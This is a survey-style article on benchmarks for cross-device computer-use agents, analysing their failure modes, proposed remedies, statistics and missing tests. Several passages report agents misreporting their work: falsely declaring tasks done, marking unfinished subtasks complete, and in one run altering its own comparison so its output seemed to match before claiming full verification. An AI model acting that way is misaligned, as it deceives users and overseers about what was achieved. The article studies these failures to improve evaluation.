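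Sometimes the agent leaves out part of the request. For instance, it completes the main spreadsheet but never sends the text message the user also wanted. Such omissions made up 20.4% of UFO3's wrong declarations, the highest share, even though UFO3 starts by dividing each request into subtasks. Li and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The planning agent may never create a subtask for one of the results, or a device agent may report that it hasn't produced a result but still mark its subtask as finished, and the system then counts the subtask as complete.

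An agent can also put a correct result on the wrong device. For example, it may read information on the first phone and save the note there, although the user wanted it on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that as a run gets longer, the agent can default to the device it used last instead of the intended one. The four models without UFO3 received the full instruction at every step, so they could have checked which device the user had named.

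In the remaining category, agents click "Save" or "Send" and stop without checking whether the action worked. This was the main cause in 19.7% of GPT-5.5's wrong declarations. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, describes a similar failure in Word. Asked to save a document as a PDF, the agent found the export option and selected PDF, but never clicked the final "Save" button.

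In the same study, some agents didn't stop when they should have. One agent created the new Excel sheet that the user wanted, then kept clicking the button and created more. Stopping too early, continuing without progress and repeating actions together accounted for 19.1% of the 2,148 attempts that were only partly successful.

### A file that never left the computer

In one JarvisGUI run, an agent lost track of its task between two devices. The task, described earlier, was to send a file of differences from Ubuntu to a phone and back.

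1. The agent types a command in the Ubuntu terminal to create the test file.
2. It compares the two files and saves the differences as diff.txt. The first two of the task's six subtasks are now complete.
3. At step 10, it plans to upload diff.txt to the network drive through the browser. Its only action is to click the Chrome icon.
4. At step 11, it turns to the phone and plans to open the Files app to find the transferred file.

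The agent hasn't opened the drive's web page, logged in or selected a file, so it hasn't uploaded anything. That leaves no file to edit on the phone, so the agent can't add a line there, send the file back or count its lines as instructed.

The harness may have contributed to this mistake. JarvisGUI gives its planning model a list of the model's earlier plans. The entry for step 10 includes the plan to upload the file using the browser, but not the fact that the agent only clicked an icon. The prompt also includes an instruction not to repeat completed steps, along with a warning that earlier steps may have failed. The model could therefore have treated the planned upload as finished. But it also received a new screenshot of the Ubuntu desktop, which could not have shown a completed upload.

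Chen and colleagues don't try to identify a single cause in such cases. An agent that moves to the next device too early may have forgotten the file path, clicked the wrong element or misread the screen, and its actions can look the same in all three cases. One could test whether the wording of the history contributed to the error by restarting the run after step 10 with a more accurate entry, such as "opened Chrome, upload not started". If the agent then uploaded the file in most repeated runs, the wording would be a likely cause.

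Chen and colleagues instead group HOLO2's failures on cross-device tasks by what the agent visibly did. Some are ordinary errors within one device's subtask, some are failed transfers, and some involve lost context between subtasks. The run with diff.txt is a failed transfer, but "lost context" would describe it almost as well. Agents also chose the wrong computer when the instruction identified the right one only indirectly, such as by mentioning the "C drive", which implies Windows, or by saying "back to the computer", which means the one the agent used before.

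The categories in DevicesWorld have the same problem. If the agent with diff.txt kept searching the phone until it reached the step limit, the main cause of failure could be labeled missing information or an unfinished upload. If it gave up and declared success, the same early mistake would count as an omitted subgoal. The share of failures in each category therefore depends partly on how soon each model stops, and a higher step limit could change it even if the agents made the same mistakes. A single label also leaves out any later errors, so correcting the main cause wouldn't necessarily make the run succeed.

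### Timing, saving and repeated actions

OS-Omni adds several kinds of error that come from the way different systems work. Shen and colleagues inspected runs and grouped the most frequent errors, but they don't give the share of each group:

- Grounding errors, such as clicking a neighbouring button or misreading a crowded document.
- State-tracking errors, such as losing a copied value between applications or forgetting a file that the task requires.
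- Persistence errors, in which the screen looks right but the agent hasn't saved or sent the result.
- Platform and timing errors, such as typing before an application has loaded or missing a confirmation step.

Platform conventions can make the same operation harder on another device. An agent might change a calendar entry in one dialog on a desktop, but on a phone it may have to turn a picker wheel, handle a pop-up panel and type on a keyboard that covers part of the screen. In cross-device tasks, an agent can also transfer an incomplete file or open the wrong file after the transfer.

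An agent that loses track of its progress can repeat work as well as omit it. In OS-Omni's imitation bank, one agent submitted the same transfer twice. In the imitation travel agency, another made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left out another. Both tasks ran on a single platform, but the same mistake could easily happen when an agent returns to a device after working elsewhere. A duplicate payment is also worse for the user than an unfinished task, because someone has to notice it and get the money back.

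### Remedies and their tests

Li and colleagues propose three remedies. The agent should keep a record of what it has found and what remains to be done, change its plan when progress stops and check every device before it declares the task complete. Partway through the verification-code task, the record might look like this:

| Item | Comes from | Goes to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 482913 | first phone | form on the desktop | in the form |
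| Contact's number | second phone | form on the desktop | not found yet |
| Submitted form | – | desktop | waiting for the number |

With this record, the agent doesn't have to find the code in its history again, and it can see why it shouldn't submit the form yet. Li and colleagues didn't test any of the three remedies, but their results for UFO3 suggest that a list of subtasks isn't enough, since it can leave out something the user wants.

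*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing all three remedies together. Its system records the current requirements, useful values such as file paths, and evidence of what the agent has achieved. A planner chooses the next step, an actor attempts it, and a verifier looks for evidence of the result. Only the verifier can mark a requirement as met or withdraw an earlier mark. When progress stalls, the system uses the evidence to decide whether to replan, try again, check further or ask a human for help.

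Wu and colleagues compared three models with and without this system on OSWorld-Verified, with up to 100 steps per task.

| Model | All tasks, model alone | All tasks, with StructAgent | Several applications, model alone | Several applications, with StructAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 46.9% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6% | 62.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 75.2% | 78.9% | 61.6% | 69.7% |

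The gains are large for the two weaker models, but StructAgent also adds other tools and a memory of earlier procedures, so the table doesn't show how much each remedy contributed. On tasks with several applications, OS-Symphony did better than StructAgent with the smaller Qwen model, reaching 32.6%, and Agent S3 did better with the larger one, reaching 54.0%. The tests used only one desktop, so StructAgent never had to record which device should receive a result.

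The evidence for replanning is stronger. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, letting the manager revise its plan more than doubled the success rate, but the experiment was small and none of its tasks required more than one device.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, tested another system that replans, with up to five workers on separate Ubuntu desktops sharing a folder. After each round, a planner reads the results and decides what to do next. Each new instruction includes every earlier result the worker needs, which addresses the loss of details that Li and colleagues saw in UFO3. The system completed 46.4% of 233 tasks, compared with 33.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone. The two systems used different models, so replanning and fuller instructions may explain only part of the gain. The most common failures were still workers' errors in operating the interface.

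*CANDID* (2026) describes a verifier that runs each time a desktop agent tries to stop. It receives the instruction, the current screenshot, recent text from the run and the agent's proposed final answer. If it finds no direct evidence that the agent saved or sent the result, it rejects the attempt and tells the agent what is missing. It also rejects the attempt if the verifier's own answer mentions any uncertainty. This strict check should catch the unsaved PDF, but it could also keep an agent working after the task is finished, like the one that kept adding sheets in Excel.

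An agent can't confirm a note on a phone from a desktop screenshot, so it has to check each device separately. If a task has four results and each takes two or three steps to reopen, checking them all takes 8 to 12 steps. That is up to a quarter of the 50 steps allowed in DevicesWorld, and correcting any errors takes more steps.

Agents can also carry out a final check and still miss the error. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs by agents in a harness called openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the agent wrote a final report, and each time it stated that it had verified every requirement. The agents couldn't see the grader's criteria, so they had to devise their own tests. In one run, the agent changed what it compared so that no differences appeared between its output and the target, then used the same comparison for its final check. A separate verifier would have the same weakness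 if it relied on the agent's comparison, so it needs to open the result itself and compare it with the user's request.

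## What the benchmarks do not yet measure

A low score on a cross-device benchmark doesn't show that coordination between devices is the problem. An agent that can't use a Windows dialog will fail any task that requires one, whether the task involves one device or three. In Li and colleagues' tests on DevicesWorld, no system completed a task that combined a phone, a desktop and the smart home. They warn against blaming only coordination, because some runs failed at ordinary operations such as finding a control on the phone or saving a file.

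Xu and colleagues found that CRAB's cross-device tasks posed difficulties similar to those of its single-device tasks. But two of the difficulties they list get worse with more devices, because the agent has more kinds of actions to confuse and more screenshots to fit into its limited history.

To measure what coordination adds, researchers would need tasks that differ only in how much coordination they require. JarvisGUI comes closest, because it divides its 150 composed tasks into three groups of 50.

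### Three groups and a missing fourth

The table shows the results for HOLO2, the best grounding model, with Qwen3-VL-Plus as the planner.

| | Parts are independent | Parts depend on each other |
|---|---|---|
| One device | not tested | 16% of tasks, 28.0% of subtasks |
| Several devices | 6% of tasks, 26.0% of subtasks | 2% of tasks, 10.6% of subtasks |

When the parts of a task were independent, spreading them across several devices barely changed subtask success. Four of the six grounding models completed a slightly larger share of subtasks on these tasks than on single-device tasks.

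Whole-task success fell for all six models, from a combined 32 completed runs out of 300 to 12. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because having three screens makes it harder for the agent to locate things. That explanation doesn't fit their setup well, because the planner also receives three screenshots during single-device tasks, and the grounding model only sees the screen of the device the planner has chosen.

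The mix of platforms may matter more. HOLO2 completed 60.7% of the basic tasks on Ubuntu, 41.7% on Android and 15.8% on Windows. A single-device task can run entirely on Ubuntu, but a task that spans two of these platforms must include Android or Windows. If the parts of a task succeeded independently at these rates, the agent would complete 37% of tasks with two Ubuntu parts, but only 10% of tasks with one Ubuntu part and one Windows part.

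Subtask success drops most when several devices and dependencies occur together. This is also the only group with file transfers, which make up 65 of its 217 subtasks. HOLO2 completed 23 of the 217. Even if none of those 23 was a transfer, it completed only 15% of the 152 other subtasks.

Failed transfers could still explain the drop, because they make later subtasks impossible. Suppose half of the 152 subtasks come after a transfer and almost every transfer fails. The agent could then realistically complete only about 76 subtasks, and completing 23 of 76 is a 30% success rate, about the same as on one device. In that case, the main problem would be the network drive's web page rather than the agent's ability to plan across devices.

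The missing group, independent parts on one device, would help to separate these explanations. Let $x$ be its subtask success rate in percent. If dependencies and additional devices each did a fixed amount of harm, the rate with both would be

$$x - (x - 28.0) - (x - 26.0) = 54.0 - x.$$

This equals the observed 10.6% if $x$ is 43.4%, which is close to HOLO2's 42.4% on basic tasks. So dependencies and additional devices quite possibly each hurt performance, and the two effects add up. But if $x$ were about 28%, neither would hurt much alone. The problem would be the combination, and transfers would be an obvious possible cause.

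### How much could be chance

HOLO2 completed 8, 3 and 1 of the 50 tasks in the three groups. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were equally hard. The table also shows the results with Kimi K2.6 as the planner, where the counts were 11, 5 and 1.

| Comparison | Qwen3-VL-Plus | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One device with dependencies, several without | 0.20 | 0.17 |
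| Several devices without dependencies, several with | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| One device with dependencies, several with | 0.03 | 0.004 |

Only the two groups at the extremes differ clearly. With Qwen3-VL-Plus, even that difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of three comparisons can easily reach 0.03 by chance. The result with Kimi K2.6 makes chance a less likely explanation, but both planners attempted the same tasks, so another set of tasks could still produce a different result.

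Chen and colleagues write that the size of JarvisGUI gives their results strong statistical power. That isn't true of the comparisons between groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

$$n \approx 7.84 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

tasks. For 16% and 6%, this is about 150, three times as many as JarvisGUI has.

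### Why the match with independence proves little

HOLO2 completes 42.4% of basic tasks and 8.0% of composed tasks. If each subtask succeeded independently at the basic-task rate, a composed task of average length would also succeed about 8% of the time. But the task groups differ in length, and the prediction no longer matches the results when calculated separately for each group.

| Group | Subtasks per task | Completed tasks predicted | Completed tasks observed |
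|---|---|---|---|
| One device with dependencies | 2.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Several devices without dependencies | 2.0 | 9 | 3 |
| Several devices with dependencies | 4.3 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions add up to 16 tasks, not 12. The agent did better than predicted in the first group and much worse in the second.

HOLO2 succeeded on 19% of the subtasks inside composed tasks. If those successes had been independent, it would have completed only about one composed task in total, not 12, so the successes must have clustered in certain runs.

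HOLO2's results show no sign of this clustering on tasks that have independent subtasks on several devices. Each of these tasks has exactly two subtasks, so the results can be reconstructed. HOLO2 completed both subtasks in 3 tasks, one in 20 and neither in 27. If each subtask had an independent 26% chance of success, the expected counts would be about 3, 19 and 27.

If HOLO2 had completed each part independently 28% of the time, it would have finished only two or three of the single-device tasks with dependencies, but it finished eight. This is probably because completing the first part gives the agent what it needs for the second, so the two tend to succeed or fail together. Some of these tasks may also have consisted entirely of easy Ubuntu work. The fall in whole-task success from 16% to 6% therefore doesn't show that a second device made the individual parts harder.

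The groups also differ in how many steps the agent has for each subtask. Every run could last up to 50 steps, which gives 25 per subtask in the group with independent parts, 20 in the single-device group and fewer than 12 in the group with both devices and dependencies. In one successful run that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent had to brighten a picture on Ubuntu and set it as the wallpaper. It typed a command for the first part at step 5 and the command for the second at step 35. If the task had also required a file transfer, the agent might well have run out of steps.

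### A matched experiment

A better experiment would give the agent the same two pieces of work under different conditions. For example, it could add up the costs in a spreadsheet and then write a total into a letter. The experiment would need five versions of each task:

| Version | Desktops used | Source of the total for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | one | the instruction |
| B | one | the agent's own result |
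| C | two | the instruction |
| D | two | the agent's own result, which the harness copies across |
| E | two | the agent's own result, which the agent has to transfer |

Both desktops would run the same system and stay visible in every version, so neither the platform nor the number of screenshots would change. The step limit would have to be generous enough for version E. If each letter stands for a success rate, $A - B$ measures the cost of a dependency on one machine, $A - C$ the cost of a second machine and $D - E$ the cost of making the transfer. The remaining quantity,

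$$B + C - A - D,$$

is positive if a dependency and a second machine do more harm together than their separate costs would suggest.

Suppose the success rates on versions A to E are 80%, 70%, 75%, 65% and 35%. The dependency lowers the rate by 10 percentage points, the second machine lowers it by 5, and combining them has no additional effect. The transfer lowers it by another 30 points. The 35% score on version E would look like poor coordination, although most of the loss would come from the transfer.

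Every task appears in all five versions, so a hard task lowers all five rates, and the experiment needs fewer tasks than one that uses different tasks for each version. Researchers could then replace the second desktop with a phone to measure the effect of a different platform.

Much of the necessary software already exists. Nine of OS-Omni's imitation services, including the shop and the bank, have versions for several platforms, all with the same starting data. Shen and colleagues designed them this way to compare the same kind of work across platforms. DevicesWorld can run several desktops or phones in one task.

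### Too few tasks, too much alike

Only 18 of CRAB's 120 tasks and 12 of OS-Omni's 300 need more than one device. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error with $n$ tasks is roughly $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. That is 28 points for the 12 OS-Omni tasks, 23 for the 18 CRAB tasks and 10 for JarvisGUI's 100 tasks.

The 12 tasks in OS-Omni all go from an Android phone to LibreOffice on a desktop (Ubuntu in six tasks, Windows in the other six) and back to the phone. A model could therefore score well by learning this routine without being good at cross-device work in general, or fail many of the tasks because of one weakness in LibreOffice.

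Benchmarks have few cross-device tasks mainly because the tasks take so much work to write. Chen and colleagues say this is largely why CRAB has only 18, and OS-Omni's tasks took more than nine hours each. Shen and colleagues plan to release further sets of 300 tasks, some with more devices per task, but they don't say how many will cross devices.

DevicesWorld has thousands of more varied cross-device tasks, but its published results come from a small selection of them. JarvisGUI could generate many more tasks automatically. Chen and colleagues also want to add tasks for elderly and disabled users, which their benchmark lacks. Examples include synchronising text-to-speech across devices and setting up remote health monitoring.

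### Deadlines and work on two devices at once

In all four main benchmarks, the agent normally acts on one device at a time, and the devices mostly wait while it chooses its next action. Some real tasks have time limits that don't allow such delays. A login page on a desktop may time out if the user doesn't quickly approve the login on a phone, and a verification code may expire.

GPT-5.5 averaged 22.1 steps and 7.9 minutes per run in DevicesWorld, or about 21 seconds per step. In the verification-code example, the agent submits the form five actions after seeing the code. At GPT-5.5's pace, that would take about 107 seconds, too long for a code that expires after a minute. Qwen3.7-Plus needed only about 8 seconds per step, so it could submit the form in about 40 seconds. It had the lowest success rate of the five systems in DevicesWorld, but it could do better than GPT-5.5 on a task with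 such a deadline.

Deadlines are hard to reproduce because, as Li and colleagues note, run times depend partly on the speed of the model service, so the same agent could get different results at different times of day. One solution is to give each step a fixed duration in simulated time. DevicesWorld's smart home can already move its clock forward, but only on the agent's command. Single-machine benchmarks have made more progress, since OSWorld 2.0 includes e-mails that arrive during a run and a pop-up that moves.

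### Devices that disappear or change

Devices can become unavailable when people put phones in their pockets, laptops go to sleep or batteries run out. Li and colleagues cite changing availability as a known problem in research on multi-device use, but each DevicesWorld task has a fixed set of devices. JarvisGUI returns a "device unavailable" error, but only for devices that the task doesn't need.

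The most direct evidence on recovering from a lost device comes from a single test in UFO3, in which one of three Linux machines disconnected during a run. The machines were all doing the same work, so losing one didn't stop the others. Recovery would be harder if the lost device were a phone holding the only copy of a code the task needs.

Benchmark designers could add disconnections without making the results less reproducible, for instance by always switching off the same device after step 10. The verifier would need to check that the agent finished the task if the device returned, and otherwise that it did whatever was still possible and reported what it could not do. Such tests should also include smaller changes, such as a phone that locks itself or a desktop that restarts with its windows closed.

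### Apple devices

The benchmarks lack cross-device tasks with an iPhone or a Mac, so they leave out many users. Shen and colleagues cite figures from March 2026 in which iOS accounts for about 32% of mobile traffic worldwide and macOS for about 15% of desktop traffic.

OS-Omni's cross-device tasks also leave out iOS and macOS, the platforms on which current agents are weakest. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results on both, completing 41.7% of the iOS tasks and 54.2% of the macOS tasks, compared with 75.2% and 79.8% for people. It completed 81.3% of the Android tasks and 85.4% of the Linux tasks. Its 83.3% on cross-device tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work across an iPhone and a Mac.

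Apple's functions for moving work between devices could make some of these tasks easier, for instance by letting an agent start an e-mail on the phone and continue it on the Mac. A benchmark could test whether agents know about and use these functions. Researchers who have the hardware could already use OS-Omni's tasks for each Apple system as parts of such a test.

### Permissions and several people

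The four benchmarks generally give one agent system access to every device it needs. In practice, an employer may forbid certain transfers on a work laptop, and a phone in the same household may belong to someone else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse cross-device agents to steal files, and call for stronger permission boundaries. JarvisGUI itself gives the agent the network drive's password in its instructions and doesn't test whether the agent respects limits on what it may move.

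*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EntCollabBench, a benchmark for business software that covers part of this gap. It simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent has its own memory, tools and login credentials. An agent in human resources can't change a record in the IT system, so it has to ask an agent with the right access and pass on the necessary details.

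The benchmark has 300 tasks. In 200 of them, the agents change business records, for example by updating a support ticket and scheduling a meeting. In the other 100, finance, legal and procurement agents decide whether a request complies with company policy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate, 62.0%, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 57.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 52.7%.

The results suggest that handovers are difficult. The agent responsible for the company's knowledge base did considerably better when it started a task than when it came later in the chain, where it often received incomplete text or no request at all. This is closer to a matched comparison than most of the evidence from cross-device benchmarks because the agent has the same role and tools in both positions, although the tasks differ.

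Many failures also came at the end of a task. Forty of the record-changing tasks have several stages, and the published percentages are consistent with an average of three stages per task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 20 of these tasks and passed 94 of 120 stages. Failing a stage automatically fails all later ones, so if every task has three stages, at least 14 of the 20 failed tasks failed only at the last. That stage usually involves communication and closing the case, and Yu and colleagues found that agents often made mistakes there with e-mail addresses, calendars and team channels.

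EntCollabBench uses three of the models it tests, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judges that decide by majority vote whether each agent did its part. The main experiments don't test one agent working alone with every permission, so they can't show how much the restrictions lower performance. The agents also call software functions directly instead of operating phones and desktops, and they all work for the same company. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover a family that shares a tablet, or two users who give an agent conflicting instructions.

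### Changes nobody asked for

An agent with access to more devices can do damage in more places. Suppose it saves a note on the wrong phone, notices the mistake and saves the note again on the right one. A verifier that checks only the right phone will accept the run, even though the first note is still on the wrong phone. The mistake matters more if the note contains a password and the wrong phone belongs to a colleague.

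OS-Omni partly tests for unintended changes. In its cross-device tasks, the phone must contain the expected new records and no others, so an extra calendar entry makes the run fail. Some of its Android tasks also check that a folder contains nothing unexpected. These checks cover only particular records and folders, so an agent could still change a setting elsewhere without being detected.

A more general check would compare every device before and after the run. Let $R$ be the changes the user requested, $H$ the harmless changes that any reasonable run might cause, such as new entries in the browser history, and $C$ all the changes that occurred. The run passes if

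$$R \subseteq C \subseteq R \cup H.$$

The first part requires the agent to do everything the user asked for, and the second forbids any other change that isn't harmless. EntCollabBench already compares its databases before and after each subtask, though mainly to confirm that the required actions took place. The method is harder to apply to whole devices, because an operating system constantly changes its own logs and temporary files. Designers would have to decide which of these changes belong in $H$, and leaving out harmless ones would make correct runs fail.

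This check should include devices that the task doesn't need. JarvisGUI blocks actions on those devices, so the agent can't do any harm there.

### Repeated runs and longer limits

The four experiments report how many tasks an agent completed, but not how often it would complete the same task over repeated attempts. For example, Chen and colleagues' confidence intervals show how much the result might change with different tasks, but not how much it might change if the agent attempted the same tasks again.

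Claude Opus 5.5 completed 10 of OS-Omni's 12 cross-device tasks. It might complete the same ten every time, or it might have a five-in-six chance on each task in every run. In the first case, a user could rely on it for those ten. In the second, the chance of completing a given task five times in a row would be

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^5 \approx 40\%.$$

Repeating the 12 tasks several times would distinguish between these cases and take relatively little time. It wouldn't make up for the small number of tasks, since ten runs of one task still test only one task. Larger benchmarks take longer to repeat: a single agent needs at least 30 hours to complete CRAB on one machine, so five runs would take more than six days.

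Short step limits also keep costs down. Chen and colleagues stop runs after 50 steps because very long tasks that involve loops are much more expensive to run. Li and colleagues argue that a lack of steps isn't their agents' main problem, since many runs that reached the limit kept repeating searches that had already failed. They also point out that Qwen3.7-Plus used the most steps and had the lowest success rate. But this compares different models, and a weaker model may simply need more steps, so it doesn't show what any one model would achieve with a higher limit.

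Researchers could measure how the step limit affects success rates without rerunning the benchmark for every limit. They could allow 300 steps, not tell the agent about the limit, and record how many steps each successful run takes. A run that succeeds after 120 steps would then count as a success under a limit of 300, but not under a limit of 50 or 100. To limit the cost, the harness could stop an agent that repeats the same action many times with no change on any screen.
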